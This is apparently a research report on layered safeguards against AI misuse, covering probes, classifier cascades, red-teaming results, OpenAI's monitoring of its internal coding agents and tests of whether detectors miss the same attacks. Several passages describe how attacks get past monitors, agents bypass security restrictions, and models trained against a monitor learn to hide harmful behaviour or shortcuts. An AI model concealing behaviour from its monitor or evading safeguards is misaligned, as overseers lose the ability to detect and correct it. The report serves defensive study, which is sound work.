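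Such a customer could instead run each conversation through an open model and have a probe judge it from that model's activations. Alfano and colleagues' results suggest that this can work. They trained a probe on Beam's activations using Beam's conversations, and it caught about 86% of harmful chunks in conversations generated by DeepSeek V4.1, averaged as before. A probe trained on DeepSeek's conversations did no better.

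This arrangement gives up the probe's main economic advantage, because the customer has to run an extra model to produce the activations. It also cannot detect anything that the closed model represents internally but that does not appear in its output. It is closer to a text classifier built on another model than to a probe on the model being monitored.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can add or remove a probe. The probe therefore protects against misuse by the customers of a company that hosts the model, but not by someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

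### Choosing a response to an alert

Blocking is the simplest response, and it works best when the alert comes early. Gray Swan tested Beam with Shade, an adaptive automated attacker, and 1,282 of its 15,507 attacks succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks through Iris at the 5% setting. Iris flagged 1,171 before Beam began its answer and 24 more during the answer, leaving 87 undetected. Blocking at each alert would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, and blocking only on alerts before the answer would have cut it to 0.72%.

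Shade received no feedback from Iris, so an attacker who could see when Iris blocked an attempt might find more ways to evade it. Blocking is also less effective in long agent sessions, because Iris's first alert sometimes came after the first harmful step, and stopping a session cannot undo a command that has already run.

Steering lets the conversation continue but pushes the model towards a safe answer. The system can insert an instruction or change the activations, as described earlier. Alfano and colleagues designed Iris with steering in mind. They tested how well its alerts match the harmful parts of a session, but not whether steering after an alert produces safe replies. A steered model might still give some dangerous help, so blocking seems the better choice for the most serious harms.

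The system can also use a stronger reviewer to check an alert before acting on it, as OpenAI does with the larger versions of GPT-5.6, so that a mistaken alert causes a delay instead of a refusal. Or it can pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when Claude Fable 5's biology classifier fires.

| Response | Effect of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | The user gets no answer | Cannot undo earlier steps |
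| Steer the model | The answer may be too cautious | The model may still give harmful help |
| Ask a stronger reviewer | The user waits longer | The reviewer can be wrong too |
| Switch to a weaker model | The answer may be worse | The weaker model may know enough to help an attacker |
| Restrict the account | The user loses access to other work | An attacker can open another account |
| Call a person | Staff lose time, and someone reads a private conversation | Too slow for most live replies |

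Account restrictions need stronger evidence than a single refusal. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the system wrongly refused about one in 3,100 harmless exchanges. If those mistakes fell evenly, a customer who made 3,000 harmless requests a year would have about a 60% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Suspending accounts after the first refusal would therefore punish many of the heaviest users. In practice the mistakes would fall mostly on people such as toxicologists, so counting refusals is not enough. A reviewer should look at what the person was trying to do across several conversations.

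Reviewing several conversations together can also reveal an attack that no single exchange would. A serious cyberattack takes many exchanges, so the developer has many chances to notice a pattern. Anthropic's self-assessments, described earlier, could help with this kind of review.

Some misuse may never trigger an alert on the guarded model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* summarises research in which fine-tuning open-weight models on harmless answers from guarded frontier models closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capabilities. A misuse classifier would be right to allow each of those answers, so a developer would have to detect this strategy by looking for accounts that collect unusually large amounts of technical material.

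Human review is practical only at the end of a cascade. The system in the earlier example escalated 55,000 of a million exchanges and refused 500. At five minutes per case, reviewing the refusals would take about 42 hours, and reviewing the escalated exchanges would take nearly 4,600. A service with a million exchanges a day would therefore need about five full-time reviewers for the refusals, or almost 600 for the escalated exchanges. Human reviewers are best used for decisions that can wait, such as whether to close an account, and for the few urgent cases where an agent could cause serious damage.

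### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's most detailed layered system monitors the agents its own staff use. The main concern is that an agent will do something nobody asked for, such as bypassing a security restriction. This problem differs from user misuse but involves many of the same decisions about probes, reviewers and people.

Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes an earlier version of the system, as it stood in March. GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and sent suspicious cases to people. Such a system can expose a problem and help prevent the next one, but it cannot stop a harmful action in progress.

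By late October, OpenAI had placed activation probes in front of the model that reviews sessions. According to *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, the probes check the monitored model's activations at every token it generates and escalate worrying signals. The next layers are the model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally human responders, who are meant to intervene before an incident grows.

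The order makes sense because the later stages need more time and information. A probe can respond within a fraction of a second, but its score does not show what the monitored agent did. An investigating agent could check files, commands and earlier sessions before the company decides whether to wake someone up.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red-teamers attack the system, and audits current internal traffic. The audits matter because recorded incidents include only those that somebody noticed. If reviewers also read a random sample of activity that the probes did not flag, they can estimate how much the probes miss.

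Random sampling works much better for common problems than for rare ones. In the earlier example of user misuse, the probe failed to escalate 10 attacks among 945,000 exchanges. A reviewer who read a random 1% of those exchanges, or 9,450, would have about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the missed attacks. Finding none would still be consistent with as many as 300 misses, which is more than the number of attacks the system caught. Sampling more heavily from exchanges that scored just below the threshold would find more of the missed attacks, though it could overlook those that the probe scored very low.

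If OpenAI trained its models to avoid setting off its internal monitors, the models could also learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. This is less of a problem with user misuse, because mostly users, not models, adapt to the defence. OpenAI's account of the system has a section on how to monitor agents without encouraging concealment. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using probe scores during training, but they regard a model's ability to evade the probe as an open question.

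### Safeguards on public models

OpenAI treats outside users separately. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. When the public gets access, the safeguards have to deal with both misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale. The account of the internal monitors also has a separate section on outside use of Astra, so we can't assume that the four internal layers screen every ChatGPT conversation.

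OpenAI uses probes as part of its defences against misuse, including in GPT-5.6. Alfano and colleagues summarise the design of its activation classifiers, which OpenAI described in November. A small neural network processes the activation at each token, and an attention probe with a decay term combines the results. OpenAI trains the classifiers with one label for each turn of a conversation. The design is closer to Google's attention probes than to Anthropic's linear probe, but the labels are less detailed than those that helped Iris locate harmful steps.

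*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that start with a probe. The evidence for a cascade is clearer for Anthropic, since Kramár and colleagues confirm only that Google has deployed the probes. Both companies have since released newer models, and each would have had to retrain its probe to keep using it with them.

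## Testing whether the layers fail together

A second detector helps only with attacks that the first one misses, so the value of a layered defence depends on how often both miss the same attack. Anthropic found that a probe's scores correlate less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores correlate with each other. However, its human testers found too few serious jailbreaks to show whether adding the probe made the system harder to break. Tests on recorded attacks provide larger samples, but they can make a defence look much stronger than it is against an adaptive attacker.

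### How shared misses weaken a second layer

Take two detectors that run in parallel, either of which can block an exchange, and suppose that each misses 5% of attacks. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of attacks that gets past both is

P(both miss) = m₁ · m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

The correlation is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both detectors miss exactly the same attacks.

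| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% | 93% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 99% |

If the two detectors' misses are independent, the second detector stops 95% of the attacks that the first lets through, but if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, it stops fewer than half. The last column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real attackers learn from their failures and would probably need fewer attempts.

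Correlated misses have the opposite effect in a plain gate, which blocks an exchange only if both detectors flag it. The gate misses m₁ + m₂ − P(both miss), which is 9.75% of attacks when the misses are independent and 7.4% when their correlation is 0.5. Shared misses are therefore most damaging in systems that rely on one detector to catch what the other misses.

Misses can be correlated even if the detectors have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder for any detector. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed about 9% of short, plain attacks, but when attacks were rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Gemini missed 21%. Suppose half the attacks in a test set are plain and half are stories, and that the misses are independent within each half. Multiplying the detectors' overall miss rates predicts that 3.7% of attacks would get past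 both, but the true figure would be 4.8%. An attacker who used only stories would get past both 8.8% of the time.

Even the 8.8% figure depends on the two layers' misses being independent among the stories. Based on the two miss rates alone, the share of stories that both layers miss could be anywhere from 0 to 21%, so a developer has to count the shared misses directly.

### Evidence that a probe adds something different

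Cunningham and colleagues compared how their detectors ranked the attacks from their evaluation of the probe. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two detectors put the attacks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between the two text classifiers.

A low correlation alone doesn't show that the probe adds useful information, because random noise in its scores would also lower the correlation. But averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's stopped substantially more attacks, which averaging in noise would not have done, so the probe must have added some useful information.

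The overall correlation does not measure how many attacks both detectors miss. In this invented example, two detectors rank five attacks from least suspicious (1) to most suspicious (5).

| Attack | Text classifier's rank | Probe's rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation is exactly 0, but both detectors rank attack A as the least suspicious. If each misses only its lowest-ranked attack, both miss A, which is 20% of the attacks. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4%.

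The detectors in Anthropic's system are also likely to miss some of the same misuse, because the probe and the text classifiers learned from the same kind of synthetic conversations. If the policy behind those conversations leaves out one way of making a weapon, all the detectors may fail to recognise it.

The probe's labels could also cause shared misses. The probe was trained on the graded scores mentioned earlier, which came from a text classifier, so it could have learned that classifier's mistakes. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well overall, but two probes with the same miss rate can miss different attacks. It would be useful to test whether a probe trained on yes-or-no labels shares fewer misses with the text classifiers.

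The layers also depend on the same software. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks. For instance, a fault that lets some requests skip the monitoring service would let them bypass both detectors, however differently the detectors were trained. The team therefore recommends testing the whole system end to end.

### Human attacks on four systems

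Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack four complete systems. The testers had to find one prompting strategy that would draw out detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

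The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that discoveries occur independently at a constant rate.

| System | Guarded model | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
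| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The system with the probe has the lowest rate, but all four intervals overlap. The last two rows are the closest comparison for judging the probe. The system with the probe received only about a quarter of their combined queries, so even if the two systems were equally hard to break, there would be about a 51% chance that no more than one of the six vulnerabilities would be found in it. The counts therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the probe helped.

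The evidence that judging requests and replies together helps is somewhat better. The three later systems, which all do this, had a total of 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because one tester may send thousands of related queries and the systems faced different tests.

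The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much when comparing the first two systems, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument is weaker for the system with the probe, since the probe takes its input from the guarded model.

Anthropic also changed the bounty's terms for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and their grading criteria for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also shifted the rewards towards strategies that worked on more questions. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the later systems may be stronger than their rates suggest. The new questions could also have been easier or harder than the old ones.

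The time needed to find a vulnerability is also inconclusive. The only serious vulnerability in the system with the probe took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery against any other system. But the quickest of thirteen discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong.

Ranking the systems would require much larger tests. If the true rates of the last two systems were 8.8 and 5.1 per million, Anthropic would need roughly 7 to 8 million queries against each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The system with the probe received 198,000 queries, which took testers an estimated 1,736 hours.

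A bounty can also miss attacks that better-equipped people would find. No participant found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Replaying stored attacks is a cheaper way to test how two layers work together. In the replay described earlier, the Iris probe cut the success rate of the automated attacker Shade from 8.27% to 0.56%. The lower figure is the product of two failure rates, one for the safeguards of the model Beam and one for Iris:

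(1,282 / 15,507) · (87 / 1,282) = 8.27% · 6.8% = 0.56%

The second factor is the probe's miss rate on attacks that had already got past Beam's safeguards. It is close to the 5.9% of harmful sessions that Iris missed in its main test, so these attacks don't seem much harder for the probe to catch. The two sets of conversations differ, so this comparison is only rough.

The average also doesn't show how the misses were distributed across goals. Shade made an average of 176 attempts at each of 88 harmful goals. Alfano and colleagues report that it succeeded at least once on 77 goals against Beam alone, and that 16 goals still had at least one unflagged success when Iris was added. So for 18% of goals, at least one attempt got past both layers, even though fewer than 1% of all attempts did.

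The 87 successes that Iris missed were concentrated in 16 goals, an average of more than five each. If they had been spread randomly across goals with equal numbers of attempts, they would have covered about 55. Iris gave complete protection for most goals in the replay but failed repeatedly on a few. A developer should examine those goals, because an attacker who finds one such weakness can keep using it.

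A replay is a weaker test than an adaptive attack because Shade searched only for attacks that worked on Beam. The 0.56% therefore measures how well Iris catches attacks designed for Beam, and an attacker targeting both layers could succeed considerably more often.

The test set that Google DeepMind calls "adaptive red teaming" has a similar limitation. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once as a story, and an automated grader checked that the guarded model's response was still harmful. An earlier version revised the attacks repeatedly, using feedback on whether they had worked, but the team dropped it because it was not significantly better. The results therefore show how the detectors handle attacks disguised as stories, but do not measure how well they withstand an attacker who keeps revising after failed attempts.

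Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite research arguing that doing so is extremely hard and may be impossible. Attackers can evade activation monitors as well as text classifiers.

### Automated red-teaming at Anthropic

Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people and adapt after each one. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic set a goal of developing a red-teaming method, probably heavily automated, that would outperform the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the company considered the goal met on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

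Anthropic described the system, called Anvil, that November in *Strengthening our safeguards with frontier automated red-teaming*. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) gives a detailed account in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions, each of which adapts its requests to the target's replies.

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
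| Eight biology questions against three generations of classifier | Best submissions to bounties that ran for weeks or months | More serious jailbreaks in 23 of 24 comparisons and equal in the other, within 24–48 hours |
| 24 pairs of cyber task and model | Tried 22 pairs and reported 11 successes, nine of which used less protected models for part of the work | Succeeded on all 24, with the first success after 0.5–3.5 hours |
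| Extracting reasoning that Anthropic hides from users | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

Anvil also has tools for checking classifier scores, which Anthropic's previous automated attacker lacked. Outsiders normally cannot see these scores, so a real attacker might need longer than Anvil. But a developer should want its testers to have this advantage, because they have only days to find weaknesses that outsiders can search for over months.

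The safeguards did slow Anvil down. Most cyber tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without them and 1,000 to 10,000 with them, and the cost of an attack rose by up to 28 times. The extra messages also give the developer more chances to notice the attacker. These results are for complete systems, so they do not show how much a probe or a text classifier contributed.

Anthropic also used Anvil to improve the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning. These classifiers serve a different purpose from blocking weapons advice, but the results show how much a replay and an adaptive test can differ in measuring the same improvement.

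| Measure | Before the improvements | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction attempts in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction attempts in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The middle rows show how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions had extracted a substantial amount of reasoning. In the replay, the miss rate fell by a factor of almost 80, but an adaptive attack needed only about three times as many requests. Real attacks also became less successful, though Anthropic made other changes at the same time and does not attribute the whole improvement to Anvil. The fifteenfold reduction in the Iris replay warrants similar caution.

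Automated testing still needs to be supplemented by human testers. When Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the biology attacks into 54 strategies, 30 appeared in both the human and Anvil samples, 18 only in the human sample, and 6 only in the Anvil sample. The human-only strategies generally worked less well, but a developer that relied on Anvil alone would not have tested them.

Test results can also go out of date as attackers' models improve. Anvil generally breaks through more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. Outsiders would have trouble using a publicly available Claude this way, because the attacking model's safeguards blocked 97% of the sessions when Anthropic left them on. But an attacker with a capable open-weight model could remove its safeguards.

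### Training a model against its monitor

If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to hide harmful behaviour instead of stopping it.

If the developer adds a penalty of λ · p to the training loss, where p is a probe's score and λ sets the penalty's strength, training can reduce the penalty in two ways. It can make the model stop giving harmful replies, or it can change the activations so that the same replies get lower scores, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. A linear probe's score is one weighted sum of thousands of numbers, so there are many ways to lower it without changing the text.

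The table gives an invented example with 1,000 test requests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 40 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 90 | 4 |
| Harmful replies missed | 10 | 36 |

The number of alarms falls by 96%, but the number of harmful replies falls by only 60%, and the number that the monitor misses more than triples. The model is somewhat safer, but the monitor is nearly useless. A developer who looked only at the alarms would see what looks like near-complete success.

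The same thing can happen to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Penalising a model for mentioning a forbidden shortcut in its reasoning can teach it to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Alfano and colleagues, citing 2025 studies by Bowen Baker, Tomek Korbak and others, note that this monitoring can become less reliable when a developer optimises a model against it.

In misuse detection, this kind of training can also make separate layers fail together. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests based on a text classifier's verdicts. If the classifier labels a disguised request harmless, training rewards the model for answering it. The model's refusals then miss the same attacks as the classifier. OpenAI's separate training of biology refusals and classifiers, mentioned earlier, is meant to reduce this risk.

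Selecting replies by their classifier scores can have a milder version of the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future systems could use classifier signals while the model is generating text. If such a system generated several replies and kept the one with the lowest score, any harmful reply it kept would tend to be one the classifier had misjudged. A developer that uses one monitor for training or selection should therefore keep a second monitor out of both and check the second monitor's recall on independently labeled cases.

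### A test procedure

To learn what each layer contributes, a developer should test the complete system alongside one version without the probe, one without the text classifier, and one with only the model's own refusals. The developer should reset the thresholds so that every version with a monitor refuses the same share of harmless traffic. Otherwise a version could look safer only because it refuses more.

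Attackers need to develop new attacks against each version of the system. If they develop attacks against the text classifier alone and the developer then replays them with the probe switched on, the probe will look more effective than it is, as may have happened with Iris. The attackers should get at least as much feedback as a real user would, and the developer should report both how many attacks succeeded and how many requests each success took.

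Running fresh attacks on every version takes a long time, so a developer needs a quicker test for routine changes. Anthropic built a set of 79 Anvil sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using this set cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours, and the versions of the defence still ranked in the same order. Such a set is useful for comparing small updates, but it can miss a weakness that takes a new strategy to exploit.

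During these tests, both detectors should score every attack, including those that the live system would never escalate. The developer can then count the attacks that produced harmful answers and that both detectors missed. In the earlier example with 200 harmful exchanges, the probe missed 36, the classifier missed 34 and both missed 10. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about six, so the correlation is modest, at about 0.13. The developer should repeat the count for each kind of attack, because an average can hide a kind that regularly gets past both detectors.

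The number of attacks determines how much such a count can show. If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks, a test of 1,000 attacks would produce two or three joint misses if the misses were independent and about 26 if their correlation were 0.5, which is an easy difference to detect. Even if the test produced no joint misses, their true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The attacks also have to be varied, since a thousand rewordings of one strategy provide little more information than a handful.

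The developer should keep all attacks by some attackers out of the training data, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they tested their probe. Otherwise a detector could do well by recognising a particular tester's habits. The developer could also hold out some automated attackers and whole categories of attack. The held-out results should be used sparingly, because repeated tuning on them effectively makes them training data.

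The remaining step is to audit live traffic that neither detector flagged. If reviewers confirm which flagged exchanges were really harmful, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both detectors missed:

missed by both ≈ (caught only by the probe × caught only by the classifier) / caught by both

In the earlier example, this gives 24 × 26 / 140, or about 4.5, but the true number is 10. The estimate assumes the detectors' misses are independent, so it is too low when they tend to miss the same exchanges. It also requires both detectors to score the same traffic. In a live cascade, the second detector scores only escalated exchanges, so the developer would have to run it on a sample of the unescalated ones too.

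A third detection method can find some of the attacks this estimate leaves out. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, having Claude assess its own conversations has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Anthropic has also used the assessments to improve its other classifiers. Reviewers should still sample the traffic that no detector flagged, because every automated method will miss some misuse.
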